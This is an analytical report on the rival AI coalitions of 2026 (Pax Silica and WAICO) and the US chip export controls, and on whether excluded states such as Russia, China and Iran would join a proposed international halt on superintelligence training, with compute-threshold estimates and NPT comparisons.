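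Counts of Pax Silica's members vary. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* gives 24 signatories, based on the State Department's list, ITIF counted 25 in August 2026, and other reports give 26 or 27. The counts probably differ because they were made on different dates and because some partners, such as Taiwan, take part without signing. Ten countries joined in one week of June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A separate AI Opportunity Statement has 35 signatories, who promise to favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

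Neither text is a treaty. *Pax Silica*, a paper from CEPA, another Washington think tank, calls the commitments vague and the criteria for joining unclear. It also notes that Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control important steps in chipmaking, were only guests, and that Germany was absent. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators in India, which signed in February 2026, expected a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in chip supply.

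On 15 November 2026 ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today published the text. The signatories agreed to protect two things:

- sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage;
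- critical infrastructure, such as the ports, energy systems and communications networks that AI supply chains rely on.

They also plan working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security. The declaration's term for the technology is "super intelligence", which for some participants means artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

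The San Francisco declaration gives the coalition a shared vocabulary but does not yet establish common export controls. Its signatories promise only to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government still decides what to control, whereas CoCom's members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Germany did not sign.

Membership does not guarantee easy access to American chips either. On the day Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department announced the rule that requires licences for advanced chips exported there.

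### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more had signed by the end of the month. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, names all 37.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
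|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
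| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Iran is a member of the organisation, but North Korea is not known to be. Iran's ambassador to China signed on 31 July at a meeting with representatives of Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, quoted by the Chinese business news site Yicai, put the number of founding members at 38 but did not name the newcomer. North Korea could conceivably be the 38th, although Beijing would have had to accept the embarrassment of offering technical cooperation to a state under UN sanctions that China itself voted for.

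Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI products with members that can supply them, training people, encouraging open-source software, and aligning "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Any state can apply to join, but the Council, in which every member has a seat, must approve the application.

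The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, at least two-thirds of all members must attend, and two-thirds of those present and voting must approve the proposal. If all 38 countries ratified the agreement, at least 26 would have to attend, and with 26 voting, a proposal would need 18 votes. China, Russia and Iran would have three votes between them, so they would need support from countries that are under no comparable controls to pass anything. China's influence would have to come from money, technology and its role as host.

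The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it. China ratified it first, in the autumn of 2026. Signatories can still withdraw by not ratifying, but members must give a year's notice to leave.

So far China has offered training and services more than computing hardware. According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with several regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If all the training places went to the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to computing power, but none of these promises includes a data centre.

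China's strongest attraction for other countries may be its AI models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to set rules would gain little support without these models, which foreign users can download and run cheaply. Governments can use them without joining WAICO, and that would remain largely true under China's draft controls on AI technology.

### Kazakhstan and the American letter

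Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groupings. In June 2026 it became the first Central Asian state to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and in July it signed the WAICO agreement. President Tokayev offered to host WAICO's regional office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China.

The membership lists mostly support this count. None of the ten San Francisco signatories belongs to WAICO. Seven members of ASEAN, South-East Asia's main regional organisation, have signed the WAICO agreement, but Mondaq found that the only ASEAN members to have signed the Pax Silica declaration were the Philippines and Singapore, neither of which is in WAICO. The overlap could still be above one, because WAICO's 38th founder is unnamed and Pax Silica may have added members recently.

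Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed Washington, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. She summarises a Reuters report of 14 August about a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The drafters urged governments to choose deliberately, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They did not name China. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change first.

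There seems to be no public record of a country leaving either grouping in response to the letter. WAICO gained a founding member between August and November. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed in San Francisco, but the letter may not be the reason, since most other Pax Silica members did not sign either. The episode is better evidence of American intentions than of what the 35 governments will do.

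Kazakhstan's behaviour makes sense because both sides want its large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, it borders both Russia and China, and it would lose bargaining power by committing to either side. A government forced to choose might pick Washington to get American chips, but it might also decide that a partner who demands exclusivity is riskier.

### Whether exclusion explains who joined

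Exclusion is a poor explanation for most WAICO memberships. Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and Senegal could buy American AI chips when they signed. Some others, including Kazakhstan and Vietnam, needed a US licence for the most advanced chips, but that requirement alone did not bar them from buying. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia came under a similar requirement in November, four months after they signed, so it cannot have caused their decision. Malaysia may have anticipated it, since Washington had considered such limits in 2025.

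Countries on the US arms-embargo list were about two and a half times as likely as other UN states to join WAICO. At least nine of the 22 listed countries, or about 41%, are among its 37 named members: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan and Venezuela. The other 28 members come from the remaining 170 or so UN states, a rate of roughly one in six.

This gap probably overstates the effect of exclusion, because several of the nine were close to Beijing or Moscow for other reasons. More than half of the embargoed countries, including North Korea, Syria and Somalia, were not on the list of members. Exclusion was at most one influence on a minority of the members.

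Exclusion from AI supply chains may explain China's interest in WAICO better than that of its partners. SESEC traces WAICO to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The initiative opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupted the AI supply chain. Officials must have drafted most of it before that week's controls, but the first broad US chip controls were already a year old. Those earlier controls gave Beijing a reason to seek partners, though most of those partners did not share that reason.

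### BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and standards

Russia, China and Iran also discuss AI in two older organisations: BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which links China and Russia with Central and South Asia. Nine of the SCO's ten members and seven of the ten BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement. Magliveras notes a suggestion that WAICO grew out of a 2025 BRICS statement on AI.

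SCO leaders agreed to strengthen coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. WAICO's agreement contains an almost identical phrase. However, each SCO government remains free to do little, because any funding for AI projects is voluntary and cooperation has to respect national sovereignty.

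India, which belongs to both groups, and the UAE, which belongs to BRICS, have signed the San Francisco Declaration. Because both groups work by consensus, India could block a joint policy of buying Chinese chips or resisting American controls. The groups are therefore better suited to making general statements on AI than to buying technology together.

Technical standards could matter more than these statements. A standard can specify how developers test a model for safety, how two programs exchange data, or what information a data centre must record. If WAICO's members adopted a test that Chinese products already passed, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage in every member country. A common software interface designed around Huawei's chips would go further by making it harder for customers to switch to Nvidia. The Soviet bloc's mainframes also shared a common standard, but it was IBM's,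 which made it easier for customers to switch away from the bloc's machines.

The post-Soviet communications body RCC, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), lists "harmonizing technical standards" as one of WAICO's main functions. The founding agreement is more modest, since members can align and coordinate standards without adopting the same ones. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will in practice allow pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards.

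China and Russia still take part in the international committee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, although an American organisation runs its secretariat. They would have less reason to do so if they were building a separate technical system.

### Votes on AI at the United Nations

The United Nations General Assembly has adopted its main resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. They include an American resolution in March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one that July, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Agreement was easy partly because neither resolution created binding duties. Magliveras argues that the UN's AI initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody there is negotiating a treaty to regulate AI.

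The excluded states have often voted differently from one another on military AI. In November 2023, a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Russia voted against it, while China, Iran and North Korea abstained. India, which faces no comparable exclusion, also voted against it. Israel, Turkey and the UAE also abstained.

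The four states split over a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. Russia and North Korea voted against it, Iran abstained, and China and the United States voted for it. A year later, the United States, Russia and North Korea all voted against a new resolution on autonomous weapons.

The United States was more isolated in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. Many American allies voted yes along with Russia and China, so the result is not evidence of a bloc.

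These are only a few votes, and governments may have cast them for military reasons unrelated to chips. A state testing autonomous weapons will probably oppose limits on them whether or not it can buy from Nvidia. Even so, the four coordinated less on AI than Russia and China did when they vetoed the monitoring of sanctions on Iran. The four seem to act together more readily against penalties on one of them than on rules for AI.

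### The UAE: access on conditions

Unlike Russia, the United Arab Emirates could secure American chips by changing its own conduct. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf, and American officials worried that Chinese companies might gain access to them through G42.

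In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement whose security terms the US and UAE governments supported. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. The US relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE again in July 2026, after Emirati support in the war with Iran, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

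The order of events is fairly good evidence that conditional access can keep a customer out of a Chinese-led market. G42 started to remove Chinese equipment after the controls tightened and before it received its largest American authorisation. It also had a commercial reason to prefer Nvidia, so it needed little persuading.

Such offers do not always work. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters, partly because Washington wanted assurances about Huawei's role in Emirati mobile networks. Huawei's network equipment was already installed, so replacing it would have been expensive, and it compared well with its competitors' equipment. Huawei's AI chips, however, were scarcer and weaker than Nvidia's. Conditional access therefore worked where American suppliers had a large lead, and it may work less well as Huawei's chips improve.

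The UAE is also unusually rich and relies on the United States for military protection. The National (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, praised the UAE's "courage" during the war with Iran and promised to reaffirm the relationship. A poorer country with no American bases might have less to offer Washington in return for the same chips.

### Malaysia's mixed choices

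Malaysia has tried to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The US Commerce Department had warned the previous week that companies using Ascend chips could be breaking American export controls. The timing suggests that the warning contributed to the reversal, although Malaysia's government described the system as a private project.

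That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips. A year later it became a founding member of WAICO, and it never signed the Pax Silica declaration.

American pressure changed what Malaysia's government said about Huawei and how it supervised Nvidia's chips, but did not stop Malaysia from joining WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation. Malaysia gives up little by joining WAICO, whereas losing access to American chips could ruin its data-centre industry. A country's purchases and enforcement policy are therefore a better guide to which chips it will use than the declarations it signs.

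If American officials approve most applications under the new licence requirement, Malaysian operators will have little reason to turn to Huawei. Long delays would give them more reason to do so, provided that Huawei has chips to spare.

### The H200: what happens when access returns

China's response to Nvidia's H200 is the closest thing to a test of whether easing exclusion reverses its effects. If exclusion alone had pushed China towards its own chips, its buyers should have returned to Nvidia when Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026. Within days, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted to enter. Officials also reportedly told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. By the end of the month, however, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.

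Something similar had happened a few months earlier with a weaker chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The United States restricted its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had said publicly that selling such chips would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a reason to be suspicious of the offer.

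Beijing's reluctance to admit American chips has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. If its main motive was distrust created by exclusion, it should have refused the chips even when Chinese companies badly needed them. If it mainly wanted to protect Huawei and other domestic suppliers, it should have admitted enough foreign chips to fill the gaps in their output. If it was bargaining, it should have accepted once Washington offered something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

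The reported approvals for large companies fit the second explanation best. But the motives overlap, since a government may protect its chipmakers partly because it fears losing foreign supplies again. The third explanation remains untested because Washington has not offered Blackwell processors for use in China.

Chinese companies reacted differently from their government. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary was seeking large amounts of Nvidia computing power in South-East Asia while Beijing promoted domestic chips. Much of the effect of exclusion on such companies could probably be undone, at least until they have rewritten most of their software for Huawei's chips. The government's commitment to self-reliance is harder to reverse, because it predates the chip controls and a large domestic industry now supports it.

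The H200 offer was also too limited to show what full access would do. Washington attached strict conditions and could withdraw the offer at any time, and Nvidia had already made better chips. An official in Beijing who had argued in January against relying on American computing power could cite as evidence the rule on rented chips that followed in November.

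## What a bloc would mean for joining a halt

That official would also have reason to read any proposal for a halt regime closely, because the main proposals tie access to chips to membership. A government under export controls could see this as an offer to end its exclusion, or as the existing controls under a new name. Its view would depend largely on who founds the regime, and above all on whether China is a founder.

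### How the proposals treat outsiders

The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Scher and colleagues want governments to postpone superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

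The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are well below current practice. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce a dangerous system.

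The rules on chips support these limits. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared and monitored sites. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

States outside the agreement would lose nearly all access to this hardware:

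- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the tools to make them, and would need permission to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced methods.
- Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too.
- The draft encourages members to use satellites and other intelligence to look for forbidden projects in non-member states.
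- If credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take "Protective Actions". It would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but could go on to sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres.

A member could leave after a year's notice, but only if it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking tools. It would then face the same treatment as any other outsider.

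Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a looser system that would supervise the largest training runs without halting them. It has four parts: national regulation, an international agency to monitor it, a chip export agreement, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models. Under the export agreement, members would withhold large quantities of leading chips from any state the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by meeting the agency's standards.

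A third proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a set limit. It combines limits built into chips, a global chip registry, and controls on chip exports and production.

Of the three, only the MIRI draft is designed around China as a founder. China and the United States would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Belfield considers an agency "composed of US allies, without China" more likely, because of the general hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Al Ramiah and colleagues build their framework around chokepoints in the supply chain rather than a particular group of founders.

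Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so joining would give China access to Nvidia's products again. Joining would not guarantee access to chipmaking tools, because any transfer would need the Council's unanimous approval and the United States could refuse. China would be accepting foreign chips while the United States could still limit its ability to make its own. China's cool response to Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that it would be hard to persuade it to accept these terms.

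Russia and Iran might gain even less from joining. Washington denies them chips because of the war in Ukraine and Iran's weapons programmes, and a halt would not remove those reasons. If Washington kept the sanctions, both countries would be accepting inspections in return for very few chips. A coalition that wanted to use chips as an incentive might therefore have to relax sanctions its members adopted for other purposes.

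### How far a small supply of chips would go

A bloc with its own chips could make a halt harder to enforce, because denying it Nvidia's products would no longer keep it from training large models. In 2024 Belfield judged that China was years if not decades away from having its own supply of the most advanced chips. That may still be true of chips that match Nvidia's best. But Chinese suppliers already sell AI cards in large numbers at home, and weaker chips can do the same work if a developer has enough of them or enough time.

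How much this matters depends on where the limit is. Suppose a Russian company obtained 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR processors, about 1.3% of planned output for 2026. Huawei announced the chip with a speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half that of an H100. If the company achieved 40% of this speed in practice, its chips would together perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

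The MIRI draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so they need no conversion. The table shows how long this cluster would take to reach various limits, and how many of these chips could reach each limit in a year.

| Operations | Significance | Time for 10,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 42 minutes | 1 |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 7 hours | 8 |
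| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on all training runs | 2.9 days | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ | A figure that regulatory proposals often use | 29 days | About 800 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | A hypothetical high limit | 4 years | About 40,000 |

If the limit were 10²⁴, a developer could reach it within a year using 80 chips. A smuggler could supply that many in a single delivery, so the coalition would have to account for almost every chip. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶, 80 chips would be far too few, and even 10,000 would take about four years to reach it. Reaching it within a year would take about 40,000 chips, which is more than 5% of Huawei's planned output and would be hard to hide.

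The 40% figure may be too high, since Huawei designed the 950PR mainly to run models rather than train them. But at half that rate the cluster would still reach 10²⁴ in less than six days.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit of 10²⁴ operations below the level at which they expect danger with current methods, so passing it would not in itself make an AI dangerous. The greater concern is that an outsider could keep going. In a month, 10,000 chips could perform more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the members' limit for a single run.

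A high limit also gives less protection as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, a model that once took 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵, which the 10,000 chips could perform in less than eight weeks. The MIRI draft restricts research on training methods for this reason, but researchers in non-member states could continue it. A coalition that chose a high limit to tolerate small leaks would therefore have to lower it over time.

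A halt could also make chip stockpiles more useful. Belfield argues that states cannot stockpile leading chips effectively, because new generations soon make them obsolete. This is a good argument while chips keep improving, but the MIRI draft would restrict research into faster ones. Chips already in Russia or China would then remain competitive until they wore out. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would have about 20 times the computing power of the Russian company's cluster.

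Al Ramiah and colleagues' idea of building limits into chips would not solve this problem on its own. Nvidia could install such limits if its government required them, but Huawei would have no reason to do so while China stayed outside. Older chips would also lack them. Built-in limits would work much better in a regime that China had joined.

### Threats against states already under sanctions

Sanctions are a weaker threat against states that have already lost most of their Western trade, such as Iran and North Korea, and a bloc could replace part of what new sanctions took away. Sanctions could hurt China far more, though they would also hurt the countries imposing them.

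Military threats have a different limit, which is that they are riskier against nuclear-armed states. Scher and colleagues cite earlier action against Iraq and Iran as precedents, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but Russia, China and North Korea have them, and an attack on a data centre in any of the three could start a nuclear war. Under the draft, members would promise not to retaliate for properly limited strikes, but this promise would not bind a state that had refused to join.

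A bloc adds little to this danger, because Russia's nuclear weapons would deter an attack even if Russia had no partners. A bloc would matter more if Russia or China extended protection to Iran. Both helped Iran in the 2026 war but neither promised to defend it, which suggests they would not.

### Joint bargaining and obstruction

Excluded states could agree that none of them would join a halt until the coalition lifted sanctions on all of them. Such an agreement would let the most reluctant member delay the others and would force the coalition to settle several disputes at once. If North Korea demanded recognition as a nuclear power, for example, China might have to choose between joining the halt and supporting North Korea.

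However, the four would want different things. China would value access to advanced chips and a say in the rules. Russia would probably care more about sanctions over Ukraine, and Iran about its oil exports and security. The MIRI draft would give China a veto but initially offer Russia none, which could widen these differences and divide the bloc, whether or not its designers intended that.

Russia might refuse to accept a lower rank than China. Scher and colleagues recognise that permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if the agreement served their interests, and they allow the Executive Council to expand. But each new seat would add a veto, so giving Russia a seat, the concession most likely to bring it in, could make the regime harder to run.

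Those vetoes would matter most for inspections. Russia and China have already shown at the United Nations that they will obstruct the monitoring of their partners. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice only if every member of the Executive Council agreed, and the inspected state would also have to approve the team's members. China could therefore block an inspection of a Russian data centre, as Russia blocked further reports on North Korea. The United States could also block inspections of its partners.

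Reversing the voting rule so that inspections proceed by default would help. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for the draft, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. But the snapback of sanctions on Iran relied on a similar reversal, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so such a rule may settle the legal question without giving inspectors access.

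The coalition could fall back on its own intelligence gathering. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other means that needed no Soviet permission. This worked partly because missile silos are large and stay in one place. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as powerful as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about data centres equivalent to 1,000 H100s and expect serious difficulty below 100.

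The Russian company's 10,000 Ascend chips would equal about 5,000 H100s, so they might escape notice. A cluster able to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year would need the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, and intelligence services could probably find it. Obstruction therefore threatens a low compute limit much more than a high one.

### One signature for most of the supply

A bloc could also make it easier for sanctioned states to join a halt. If Russia, Iran and North Korea came to depend on Huawei, an agreement between the United States and China would cover their main supplier as well as nearly all the world's other chip production. If exclusion instead led Russia and Iran to build their own advanced chip industries, the coalition would need to persuade each of them separately.

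Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries. The coalition would offer security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would sanction states that still refused to join. Their prediction is plausible for countries that buy chips from the United States or China, because those countries would have no comparable supplier outside the agreement. But no attempt to restrict a technology this valuable has tested the prediction.

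Russia does not yet depend on Huawei this much, because it still relies mainly on grey imports of Nvidia cards. Beijing could stop Huawei's sales and police its own traders, but Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India would also have to close their routes. Their governments would probably be easier to persuade than Russia's. Chips already in Russia would remain there.

Beijing could press its partners by withholding new chips, spare parts and software updates, and its new register of technology transfers would help it decide where to apply pressure. A Russian data centre built around Huawei's products would be more exposed to this pressure than one full of smuggled Nvidia cards, whose owners already manage without the manufacturer's support.

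A state that can restrain a partner may choose not to. China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and then tolerated many breaches. A halt might give China a stronger motive to restrain Russia, because if it had stopped its own most advanced AI projects, it would not want Russia to overtake it. It might still tolerate Russian violations if it suspected the United States of cheating, or if it valued Russian support in a crisis over Taiwan.

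Dependence on China would therefore make Beijing's decision about a halt matter more. China could help bring in or contain the other states if it joined, but could supply them if it stayed out. Belfield's system would probably begin with China outside, which makes it more vulnerable to a bloc than the MIRI draft.

### How well Moscow restrained its clients

The Soviet Union's support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known case of a rival power helping the United States restrict a dangerous technology. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty at disarmament talks in Geneva, and it came into force in 1970. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to cooperate. In particular, it wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

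It had much less success with some partners than with others.

| State | Relationship with Moscow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact allies | Military alliance; Soviet reactors and fuel | All joined by 1970 |
| China | Ally that received nuclear help until 1959 | Tested a bomb in 1964; joined in 1992 |
| India | Friendship treaty in 1971; major arms customer | Tested a nuclear device in 1974; never joined |
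| Iraq and Libya | Arms customers | Joined, then secretly sought nuclear weapons |
| Cuba | Ally that relied on Soviet aid | Did not join until 2002 |
| North Korea | Ally that received a Soviet research reactor | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

Moscow succeeded most clearly in Eastern Europe, where it had troops in several countries and dominated the supply of reactor fuel. It usually took back the spent fuel, from which its allies might have extracted plutonium. Romania complained during the negotiations that the treaty was unequal, but still joined.

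Soviet nuclear aid to China shows the risk of helping a partner too much. Soviet experts gave China much of the knowledge it needed for a nuclear programme before Moscow cut off assistance, and five years later China had a bomb. If Huawei taught Russian companies to design and make AI chips, Beijing might likewise be unable to take that knowledge back. It would keep more control by selling only finished chips, as China's draft export rules encourage.

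North Korea shows how a supplier's influence can fade. It joined the NPT under Soviet pressure while seeking Soviet power reactors, but delayed accepting full inspections until 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Moscow had little left to offer. A Russian promise to observe a halt might be just as fragile if it depended on Chinese chips and the supply stopped.

Cuba never built a bomb, but it rejected the treaty as discriminatory for more than three decades. Its heavy dependence on Soviet aid was not enough to make it sign.

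Russia today has more in common with China in the 1950s than with Bulgaria in the 1970s. It is a large military power with nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the Security Council and a strong sense of its own status, and China has no troops there. Iran and North Korea are weaker, but both have often defied the states that help them. The history of the NPT therefore supports the claim that Beijing could influence its partners, but not the stronger claim that they would follow it into an agreement.

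A halt would also demand more of China than the NPT demanded of the Soviet Union. The NPT let the Soviet Union keep its arsenal while most of its allies renounced nuclear weapons, whereas a halt would restrict China's own AI companies. A halt might be easier to defend to other countries, because the two leading powers would accept the same limits on training as everyone else. But the vetoes in the MIRI draft would still give those two powers a higher status. Belfield expects his chip agreement to face the criticism that many states make of the NPT, that it divides countries into those allowed a capability and those denied it.

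The most serious difference between the NPT and a halt is how many failures each could survive. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the NPT and name India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as states that acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty or after leaving it. Pakistan and Israel had close ties to the United States, which still failed to restrain them. Most experts nonetheless consider the treaty a success. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a single failure of a halt could be as disastrous as a large nuclear war.

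### Talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Nobody has yet invited the excluded states to join a halt, so how they would respond is unknown. The closest evidence is the talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026, which continued while both governments tightened control over AI technology.

Xi ended a three-day visit to Washington on 25 September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The White House said the channel would help calm serious incidents, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site. It did not say when the channel would open, what would count as an incident or what each side would have to disclose. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry listed both measures in an eight-point consensus with the United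 States.

The two governments had some difficulty even with the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. A halt treaty would need both governments to accept much more exact terms, such as what counts as one training run.

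Trump said after the visit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The September agreement was therefore about managing AI competition and included no commitment to slow it. However, the two governments took the same position on Iran's nuclear commitments, which is modest evidence that Beijing will discuss a partner's dangerous technology with Washington.

Scher and colleagues suggest steps that could lead to their treaty. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and limited sharing of information. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other in confidence and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. The incident channel belongs among the early steps, and how useful it is will depend on what the two sides agree to report.

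Over the next two months, China proposed export controls on AI technology and the United States extended its chip controls to rented computing. Xi nevertheless called for cooperation on AI before meeting Trump in Shenzhen in November. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes how the chip curbs and the Nvidia chip affair remained issues for Trump going into the meeting.

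Trump met Xi and Putin on 19 November, and the three then held a joint session. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When a journalist asked what these would involve, he said they had not discussed definitions. Putin told reporters that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch certain uses of AI to prevent security threats.

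The two leaders had not discussed what their safeguards would mean, so they could hardly have settled a limit on training or a system of inspections. Later accounts made the result sound more definite. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) quoted Trump in its headline as saying that the summit had agreed on controls for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two leaders' different positions on the same day. Trump could support minimal national safeguards and oppose global regulation without contradicting himself, but a halt would require global rules.

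The meetings show that tighter controls had not ended contact on AI safety, though the reason may have been trade as much as AI. In September the two governments had agreed to extend their trade truce for two months beyond 10 November, so neither had much reason to provoke a public quarrel in Shenzhen. If the truce broke down and the talks continued, that would be stronger evidence that cooperation on AI could survive exclusion.

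The talks also offer little evidence that excluded states bargain as a group. China agreed to the incident channel with the United States alone, without making it conditional on relief for Russia, Iran or North Korea. Putin took part in Shenzhen but appears to have gained only a general statement on AI, and Iran and North Korea did not take part. Beijing might still coordinate with its partners if Washington proposed binding limits. But in November the US president made the clearest public objection to global rules, although both Belfield and the MIRI draft rely on the United States to lead them.
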